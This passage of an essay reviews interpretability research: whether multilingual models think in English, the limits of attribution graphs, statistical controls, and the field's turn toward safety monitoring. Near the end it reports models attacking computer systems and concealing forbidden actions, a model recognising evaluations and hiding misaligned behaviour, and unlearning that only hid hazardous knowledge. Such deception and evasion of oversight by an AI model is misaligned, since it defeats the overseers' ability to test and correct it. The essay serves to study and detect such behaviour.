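Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended this to whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model produced "eau", "lac" and "soleil". Small grammatical words such as "du" didn't appear in English first. The researchers had four models write 720 sentences each and counted how many words had an English equivalent in the lens's output:

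| Model | Languages it was trained for | Words with an English equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 50% |

These figures include words like "water", which is spelled the same in Dutch and English, so some of the apparent English may not be English. Even so, the most multilingual model showed the least apparent English.

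Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals. Steering vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than those computed from sentences in the language the model was writing. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models make key decisions in a space centred on English. This is stronger evidence than the lens alone because it involves an intervention. However, the models had seen far more English than Dutch, so the English vectors may have worked better because they captured the same shared concept more cleanly.

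### Why the logit lens may favour English

The logit lens can only answer with words, even if the mid-layer vector doesn't represent a word in any language. If $h$ is the mid-layer vector, and $u_{\mathrm{en}}$ and $u_{\mathrm{zh}}$ are the vectors that the lens uses to score "flower" and its Chinese translation, the lens gives them probabilities in the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{en}}}{p_{\mathrm{zh}}} = e^{(u_{\mathrm{en}} - u_{\mathrm{zh}})\cdot h}.$$

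Suppose $h$ encodes the concept of a flower, which both languages share, but lies slightly closer to the English word than to the Chinese one. If the English word's score is higher by just 3, "flower" comes out 20 times as likely as the Chinese word. The lens would then show almost pure English, even though the model had not translated anything.

Wendler and colleagues prefer this interpretation of their own results. They found that the middle-layer vectors in Llama 2 pointed largely in directions that the lens can't detect because they have little effect on the next word. They suggest that the model works with concepts, and that these are "biased toward English" because of its training. *LinguaMap* (2026) nevertheless sums up this study and others as evidence of internal "English-thinking".

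Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to convert mid-layer activity into the model's final prediction. It would have turned an English intermediate step into Chinese, hiding the English they were looking for.

The same lens gives different results in different models. *Getting More from Less* (2024) found no English in the middle layers of Qwen1.5, a Chinese model family whose training was less centred on English. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), a model was given audio clips and prompted entirely in English, yet 38.5 per cent of the leading words read from its middle layers were Chinese and 52.6 per cent were English. For one music clip, the word for music appeared in five languages. It is more plausible that the model holds a concept close to words in several languages than that it translates English into Chinese in order to think, which the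 reasoning behind the popular claim would imply.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues avoided reading activity as words. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and built an attribution graph for each prompt. In all three, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language of the prompt. The researchers then replaced each part in turn:

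| Part replaced | Change | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Opposite to synonym | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Small to hot | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | One language to another | The same answer in the new language |

The replacement features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. In each language, the synonym features took effect only at about four times their normal activity. That level is unnaturally high, but because it was similar in all three languages, it suggests that the features fit equally well into the computation in each.

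Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The counts differ because a feature can be active on a prompt without influencing the answer enough to survive pruning. The circuits are therefore similar in outline, but which features influence the answer varies a good deal between prompts.

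Lindsey and colleagues tested whether this sharing extends beyond one question by comparing the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. They measured overlap as the number of features active on both versions divided by the number active on either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. The difference between the two models was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet.

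English still has a special role. The shared features for largeness connect more strongly to "large" and "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages. Those words rely more on features for saying a particular word in a particular language. The features that detect an English quotation also suppress features that would push the answer away from English. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output.

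### Shared concepts or English concepts

The swaps show that Claude doesn't handle each language separately, but they don't by themselves rule out that it translates every prompt into English. If it did, features from an English prompt should also work in French. Much of the other evidence for shared concepts has the same limitation.

In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that mattered for text in each of six languages, across 20 open models. Within the same series, newer models had more neurons shared by all six languages relative to neurons specific to one, and the shared neurons became relatively more important. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence of abstract thought that doesn't depend on any language. But English was one of the six, so if a model translated everything into English,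 the neurons that process English would also count as shared.

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to separate a concept from its language. They ran Llama 2 7B on a prompt for translating "book" from German to Italian and copied its activity at the last token into a prompt for translating "lemon" from French to Chinese. Copying the activity at layers 12 to 16 made the model write the Italian for "lemon", while copying it at later layers produced the Italian for "book". The output language had therefore reached the last token at an earlier layer than the concept did.

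The researchers then averaged the activity for a concept over five pairs of languages, none of which included English, and inserted the average into the French–Chinese prompt. This made the model more likely to give the right Chinese word than inserting activity from a single pair did, and the same happened in other models, including Aya 23 8B and Qwen 1.5 7B. The result is strong evidence against separate concepts for each language, at least for simple nouns, because averaging separate concepts should have produced something incoherent. It is weaker evidence against translation into English, because the average of five copies of the same English word would still represent that word.

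A more direct test is to remove English from the training data, which Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) did in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained small 12-layer models on five languages, with English making up between 20 and 90 per cent of the text, and another on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They scored each transcoder feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

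$$H(f) = -\sum_l p_l(f)\log p_l(f),$$

where $p_l(f)$ is the share of the sequences activating feature $f$ that are in language $l$. A feature that responds to one language scores zero, and one that responds equally to all of them gets the highest score.

In every 12-layer model, scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model without English showed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. A shared middle stage therefore doesn't need English, or any dominant language. English does affect this stage in models that include it, since the overlap between other languages' features and English ones grew from 77 to 84 per cent as the share of English increased. These models are tiny, though, and a large model trained mostly on English could rely on it more heavily.

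Learning another language also affects how a model represents English. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with models that had also learned a second language. The second language changed where the models placed English concepts such as "wedding dress" relative to other concepts, so the space the languages share is not simply English.

A stronger test would use words from another language that English does not distinguish. Spanish, for example, has "pez" for a live fish and "pescado" for fish as food. A model that replaced both with the English word "fish" would need to store the difference separately, while a model with concepts shared across languages could represent it directly.

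### When the output language is settled

*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) examined whether language or content becomes available first. The researchers found sentences that a model translated well between one pair of languages but badly between another. They then copied activity at the last token of the prompt from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time.

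In the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, copying activity from a prompt that asked for English began to switch the output into English around layers 15 and 16. It made no measurable difference whether the activity came from the same sentence, a different sentence or an average over many, so the activity at that point carried a language and not a meaning. Content began to transfer at layer 17. On a reading test, copying from a correctly answered version of the same question gave 22 per cent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17. Copying from a different question left accuracy near chance.

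Switching the output to a language other than English worked much less often, and mostly only from layers 22 to 24. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order, though the stages were less distinct in Llama.

Qian and Scherrer interpret the early signal as an English default, but the activity that produced it came from prompts asking for English. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can be pushed into English early and easily than that it always starts there. Either way, the signal doesn't look like an English draft of the answer, because it appears before the answer's content does.

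Copying whole vectors put 76 to 97 per cent of outputs into English, but adding and removing the relevant sparse features in Gemma left the figure at its usual 0 to 5 per cent. A study based only on features would therefore have missed this signal. The features may have been too incomplete to capture a change the model makes easily.

### The language of written reasoning

The popular claim that models think in English is often literally true of the text that reasoning models write before they answer. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that models reasoned mainly in English for most prompt languages, including languages with different scripts and amounts of training data. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues) found that even the most advanced models tested often reverted to English, and that making models reason in the user's language reduced accuracy.

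Other models mix languages. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B-preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, mixed languages in 77.4 per cent of its answers to maths problems in Chinese, switching about seven times per problem. It mixed languages in only 0.6 per cent of its answers to English prompts. Some switches were to stock phrases such as "Final answer", which the model may have learned as part of the format.

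A preference for writing in English doesn't show that the model computes each word in English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used the logit lens to compare Swallow and CAT-Thinking, two models in a study of Japanese reasoning. Their balance of English and non-English tokens was similar through most of the layers, and Swallow moved towards English and CAT-Thinking away from it only in the last few. The lens evidence is only suggestive here too, but models that look alike in their middle layers can evidently end up writing in different languages.

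## How far internal evidence can settle these disputes

Researchers who disagree about whether models think in English mostly accept the same data but interpret it differently. Internal evidence has refuted some popular explanations, but in this dispute it has mainly changed what people argue about. How much it can settle depends first on the form of the claim.

### What one traced case can prove

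The carrot couplet refutes the claim that models never plan ahead, but it doesn't show that they usually do. Many more couplets wouldn't show that either if researchers selected them because the tracing worked. Lindsey and colleagues got useful graphs for only about a quarter of their prompts, and they call their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". A mechanism with a few clear steps is easier to trace than an answer that depends on hundreds of weak influences, so the successful cases will probably make a model look more orderly than it is.

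Failing to find a mechanism is harder to interpret, because the method might have missed it. Suppose a researcher thinks a model is as likely to plan as not. Her method never gives false alarms, and it detects a plan with probability $d$ if there is one. If she finds nothing, the probability that the model planned anyway is

$$\frac{1-d}{2-d}.$$

Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a plan, and a test then finds none. If the test detects half of all plans, the chance that the model has one is still one in three. If it detects 95 per cent of them, the chance is about one in 20. A negative result is therefore weak evidence unless the researchers estimate what they could have detected, as Jacopin did when he swapped all the activity at the newline in Gemma 2 2B.

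Behaviour can be an even worse guide to what a model lacks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined open models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seem to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, so someone who only asked the models questions could have wrongly concluded that it was gone.

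### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, and even the best version of that model matched the original's next token only about half the time. Ameisen and colleagues made this test harder by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

Ameisen and colleagues correct their replacement model for a single prompt so that it matches the original model exactly. This match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way, because the corrections would produce it however poor the imitation was. They compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point and can diverge from it further away. The better test is whether both models respond alike when researchers alter their internal activity. They report that the responses generally agreed, with some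 deviations.

The graphs also don't explain attention, which in some cases may be most of what needs explaining. Anthropic researchers have since begun to work on this. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave 129 questions, each with two possible answers, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which got them all right. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent.

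Goel and colleagues traced the errors to attention heads that would normally attend to the correct answer. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature to reduce that attention. Steering against the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. A random disturbance could have produced about 50 per cent on questions with two options, so this recovery is much better evidence of a cause than a repair to a single wrong answer about 9.11. They also tested several rival explanations. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

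The graphs also omit inactive features, which matters when a model does something because one feature has switched another off. For example, if Claude's familiar-name features completely suppress its default refusal, the refusal features don't appear in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues could identify them because they had also traced the refusal about Michael Batkin. Comparing two prompts is a reasonable remedy, but researchers have to suspect what is missing before they can choose the second prompt.

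Even after pruning, a graph can have tens of thousands of connections. The published diagrams show a handful of groups, which the researchers formed by hand and describe as "subjectively determined simplifications". Two people could group the same features differently and give somewhat different explanations. Anthropic published the fuller graphs in an interactive viewer, so readers can look for connections that a diagram omits. Lindsey and colleagues say they tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing which cases to present. If they kept to this, they chose cases because the graphs were readable, before they knew whether the interventions would work.

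The interventions also have weaknesses. Researchers had to push some features to several times their normal activity, and the couplet study does not report the strength it used. Jacopin's experiments show how much such choices can matter. The most effective strength varied from 1 to 25 across his seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. In one small Qwen model, injecting a different feature changed the effect from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times. The size of the effect depended more on the transcoder than on the language model.

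The method also guarantees some agreement between a graph and an intervention. The method used on Claude holds activity at chosen values up to a certain layer, so the effects on features before that layer have to match the graph's direct connections. Only the effects on later features and on the model's output could show that the graph is wrong. The change in output from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is therefore stronger evidence than changes between features.

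Lindsey and colleagues answer critics of attribution graphs by comparing the method to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries it makes possible. This comparison is a good defence of using attribution graphs to find mechanisms nobody had thought of. It helps less in a dispute about what models usually do, because settling that requires knowing how often the method fails and what it tends to miss.

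### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a complete search with perfect tools may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks to compute simple logical functions, including XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both procedures give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

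The XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every possible circuit in it. They removed everything outside each circuit and checked whether the circuit still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. The researchers then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit that fitted its activity. That makes 45,543 explanations for one network, and most of them are incompatible with each other.

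They also worked in the other direction, starting with two procedures for XOR and searching the network for neurons that behaved like each procedure's intermediate steps. They tested each match with a strict form of activation patching, swapping activity between runs and checking whether the output always changed as the procedure predicted. Both procedures passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to match their steps to neurons. An explanation can therefore pass a causal test even when other explanations would pass it too.

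As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell as networks learned more functions at once, up to about four. Language models do many things with the same weights, so this effect could limit the number of interpretations for them too. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

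The problem may be less severe in language models than in these networks. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so few cases could distinguish two explanations. With a language model, researchers can vary a prompt in endless ways and see which explanation fails. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with size should show why.

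Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because several were often equally simple. Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts and controls what a model does. Méloux and colleagues recount one such exchange. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that patching can activate dormant pathways, which play no part in an ordinary run. Wu and colleagues replied that explanations from the criticized method were still useful for prediction and control. That may be enough for engineering, but a dormant pathway would be poor evidence of how models ordinarily rhyme or add.

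Many popular disputes can be settled without a unique explanation, however. Swapping Texas for California was enough to reject the claim that Claude only goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", although nobody knows exactly how it finds state capitals. Any explanation that fits the result must give the state some role. The lack of a unique explanation matters more when researchers say which algorithm a model runs, as in the disagreement over whether models use trigonometry or heuristics to do arithmetic.

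### Convincing findings in untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested so many spots that some matched by chance, and they had not corrected for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the dead salmon experiment with a language model. The researchers took BERT, an older language model from Google, and gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing. They ran 300 film reviews through it and looked for signs of whether each review was positive or negative. Some patterns of activity correlated with the answer, and a simple probe predicted it better than chance.

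Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the correlations, but other false findings are harder to remove. Even a random network turns different words into different vectors, so a probe can learn that reviews containing "dreadful" tend to be negative. The probe has then found information that was already in the text, not something the network worked out. The paper cites similar results for some causal methods and for sparse autoencoders, which found features that seemed interpretable in random networks.

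The remedy is to run the same analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism, and to report how much stronger the result is in the real one. Randomising all the weights is one way to do this. Others are to randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels, or use a copy of the model from early in its training. If a researcher compares the real network with $B$ random ones, the smallest p-value she can get is

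$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{B+1}.$$

Twenty random networks are enough to get a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the three random sets of neurons in the Bible-verse experiment were too few.

Jacopin's rhyme study shows how such a control can change a conclusion. Steering had worked at only one position, next to the end of the prompt, which suggested that the model chose its rhyme there. A reviewer objected that any feature might have the most influence there. Jacopin then injected random features, each promoting its own token. They also had their greatest effect at the last position in all ten trials on Gemma, nine of ten on Llama and six of ten on Qwen.

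The position of the effect alone was not evidence that the model was choosing a rhyme, but its strength was more informative. In Gemma, no random feature raised the probability of its own token above 0.000004, while the rhyme feature raised its token's probability to 0.48. When Jacopin shuffled Gemma's weights, the large effect disappeared.

Random networks can expose a method that finds mechanisms everywhere, but they can't choose between two explanations that both fit a trained model. For that, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a small model that has to answer questions about the large one. A question $q$ might be what happens to the output when someone suppresses a certain feature. The score of an explanation $e$ is its average error,

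$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D\big(\text{what the model does},\ \text{what } e \text{ predicts}\big)\right],$$

where $D$ measures the size of each error. The evidence identifies an explanation only if no other has an equally low score. In Claude's addition, for instance, a changed last digit fitted both carrying and separate routes, and only the effect on the estimate of the total could tell them apart.

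The paper asks researchers to state which questions they tested, which explanations they considered, what assumptions they relied on and which alternatives remain. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report them all. Some may object that better methods will remove the false findings. The paper replies that many recent improvements, such as random baselines for probes, are already statistical controls under another name. Others may object that a useful explanation doesn't need such checks, but a test of usefulness without a control can also produce false findings.

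These standards are not meant for exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest ideas. Much of the Claude study was exploratory, so it would be unfair to criticise it for not ruling out every alternative. But people now cite its findings as settled facts about how chatbots work, and the stricter standards apply when the findings are used that way.

### Names for features

When researchers label features, they can read a popular theory into the evidence that was supposed to test it. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers thought meant "God" but that might also respond to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and even to text with no apparent connection. According to the same post, teams that mapped the features of the same model got different results.

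Labels such as "planned word" and "known answer" are riskier than "God" because they describe what a feature is for. Someone who read only the label "known answer" would conclude that Claude thought it knew a paper by Karpathy, when the experiment showed only that certain features make a refusal less likely. Restating a finding without the label is a useful check. "Suppressing these features at the newline changed the last word of the line" is still a striking result, but the claim that "Claude has metacognition" would no longer be supported.

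Automatic labels don't remove the problem. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe activity in full sentences, which are easy to believe, but their training does not directly reward faithful or easily interpreted descriptions. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. The researchers backed this up with independent methods, which is the right way to use such a tool.

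Researchers also disagree about what to label. The case for transcoders rests on the view that single neurons respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the evidence for this. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (each neuron's positive or negative direction) have one main job, and that only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs. Often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

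In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, a review of reactions to the essay, thezvi points out that the two figures aren't directly comparable. Cammarata also says the exact number depends on how one treats weak activity. This matters for cases like Llama's Bible-verse neurons.

If he is broadly right, future studies could trace a model's own neurons and avoid the errors of a replacement model. Shone and Dunlap's results give this some support. Single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, though they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But knowing what each neuron responds to would not explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

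### Closed models and old models

Much of the best-known evidence in these disputes comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose internals only Anthropic can examine. Outsiders can read the published graphs, but they can't run a new prompt through the transcoder or repeat an intervention with a better control. The people who built the tool therefore also chose the cases and checked the results. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and Anthropic's researchers have been unusually open about their failures.

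Anthropic has released more of its recent tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published trained autoencoders for several open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) released code and a public demonstration for an improved version of the Jacobian lens. The original lens averaged over many positions in a text, some of which added enough noise to spoil the readings. The new version discards most of these noisy positions and recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Outsiders can use such releases to test whether a method works on an open model, but not whether its results for Claude were correct.

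Age is a problem for both open and closed models. Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old, and many of the open models in these studies are older or much smaller than the chatbots people use now. An ability found in a small model is likely to exist in some form in larger ones, although it may work differently. Limitations are much less likely to last. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Results about which problems require written steps therefore go out of date quickly.

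### The retreat from complete explanations

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into readable parts and describing how they work together. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced a substantial shift in the team's priorities. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour not mentioned in their output and finding its causes.

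Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, reading their text becomes a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. The difficulty of the original goal also played a part, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to reach, while turning internal activity into text has gone better. The team already uses tools for this in its monitors but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

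Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that nearly complete reverse-engineering still seems "far out of reach" and that researchers in the field easily fool themselves. They spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mainly by measuring how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reproduced a model's activity. The scores improved, but it was unclear what that meant. They also tested the concrete prediction that classifiers built on readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, and found it mostly false.

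They now prefer tasks whose results can prove them wrong. Their example is an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests. The auditors suspected that the model recognised the tests, so they subtracted a direction associated with that recognition. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. The auditors found this without a full account of how the model works.

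Not everyone has accepted the retreat. One reader of the DeepMind post objected that major discoveries often come from curiosity with no application in mind, and Cammarata thinks the prospects for understanding whole networks are better than he had feared. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, still studies complete explanations, but only of tiny networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that the centre believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and its serious attempt to understand one with 432 failed. By comparison, the smallest language model in the rhyme studies has about 600 million parameters.

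None of this invalidates the experiments on rhymes or state capitals, which didn't depend on explaining the whole model. But nobody can yet conclude from them that a model does *only* what a diagram shows, because the diagram covers a small fraction of the computation, even for the prompt it describes.

### What a fair test would look like

Settling the letter-counting dispute still requires a clear test. Datta and colleagues showed that small models encode how many times a letter occurs in a word, but not that the models use this count to answer. A researcher could test this by changing the encoded number of r's in a word from two to three and checking whether the model's answer changes.

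Before changing the count inside the model, the researcher should write down what each explanation predicts. If the model uses the count, its answer should change from "two" to "three", and its answers about other letters in the word should stay the same. If it gives a default answer or recalls a fact about the word, changing the count should not have this effect. Using invented words would make recall unlikely. She should also decide beforehand how many answers must change for the prediction to succeed, and publish the words on which it fails.

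The researcher should keep the altered activity within the range the model produces on ordinary words, since a stronger change might activate a pathway the model otherwise never uses. For comparison, she could make changes of the same size in at least 20 random directions, and in directions from probes trained on shuffled labels. Some trials should start from correct answers, so that she doesn't mistake a change that merely disrupts the model for a repair. If altering the count has no effect, she should check whether the method can detect a count that a model is known to use, such as Claude's count of characters in a line or a similar count in an open model.

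She would then need to repeat the test on models from several families, including recent ones. If Ma and Rui had patched only one model, their conclusion about whether language models pass a rhyme through the newline would have depended on which model they chose.
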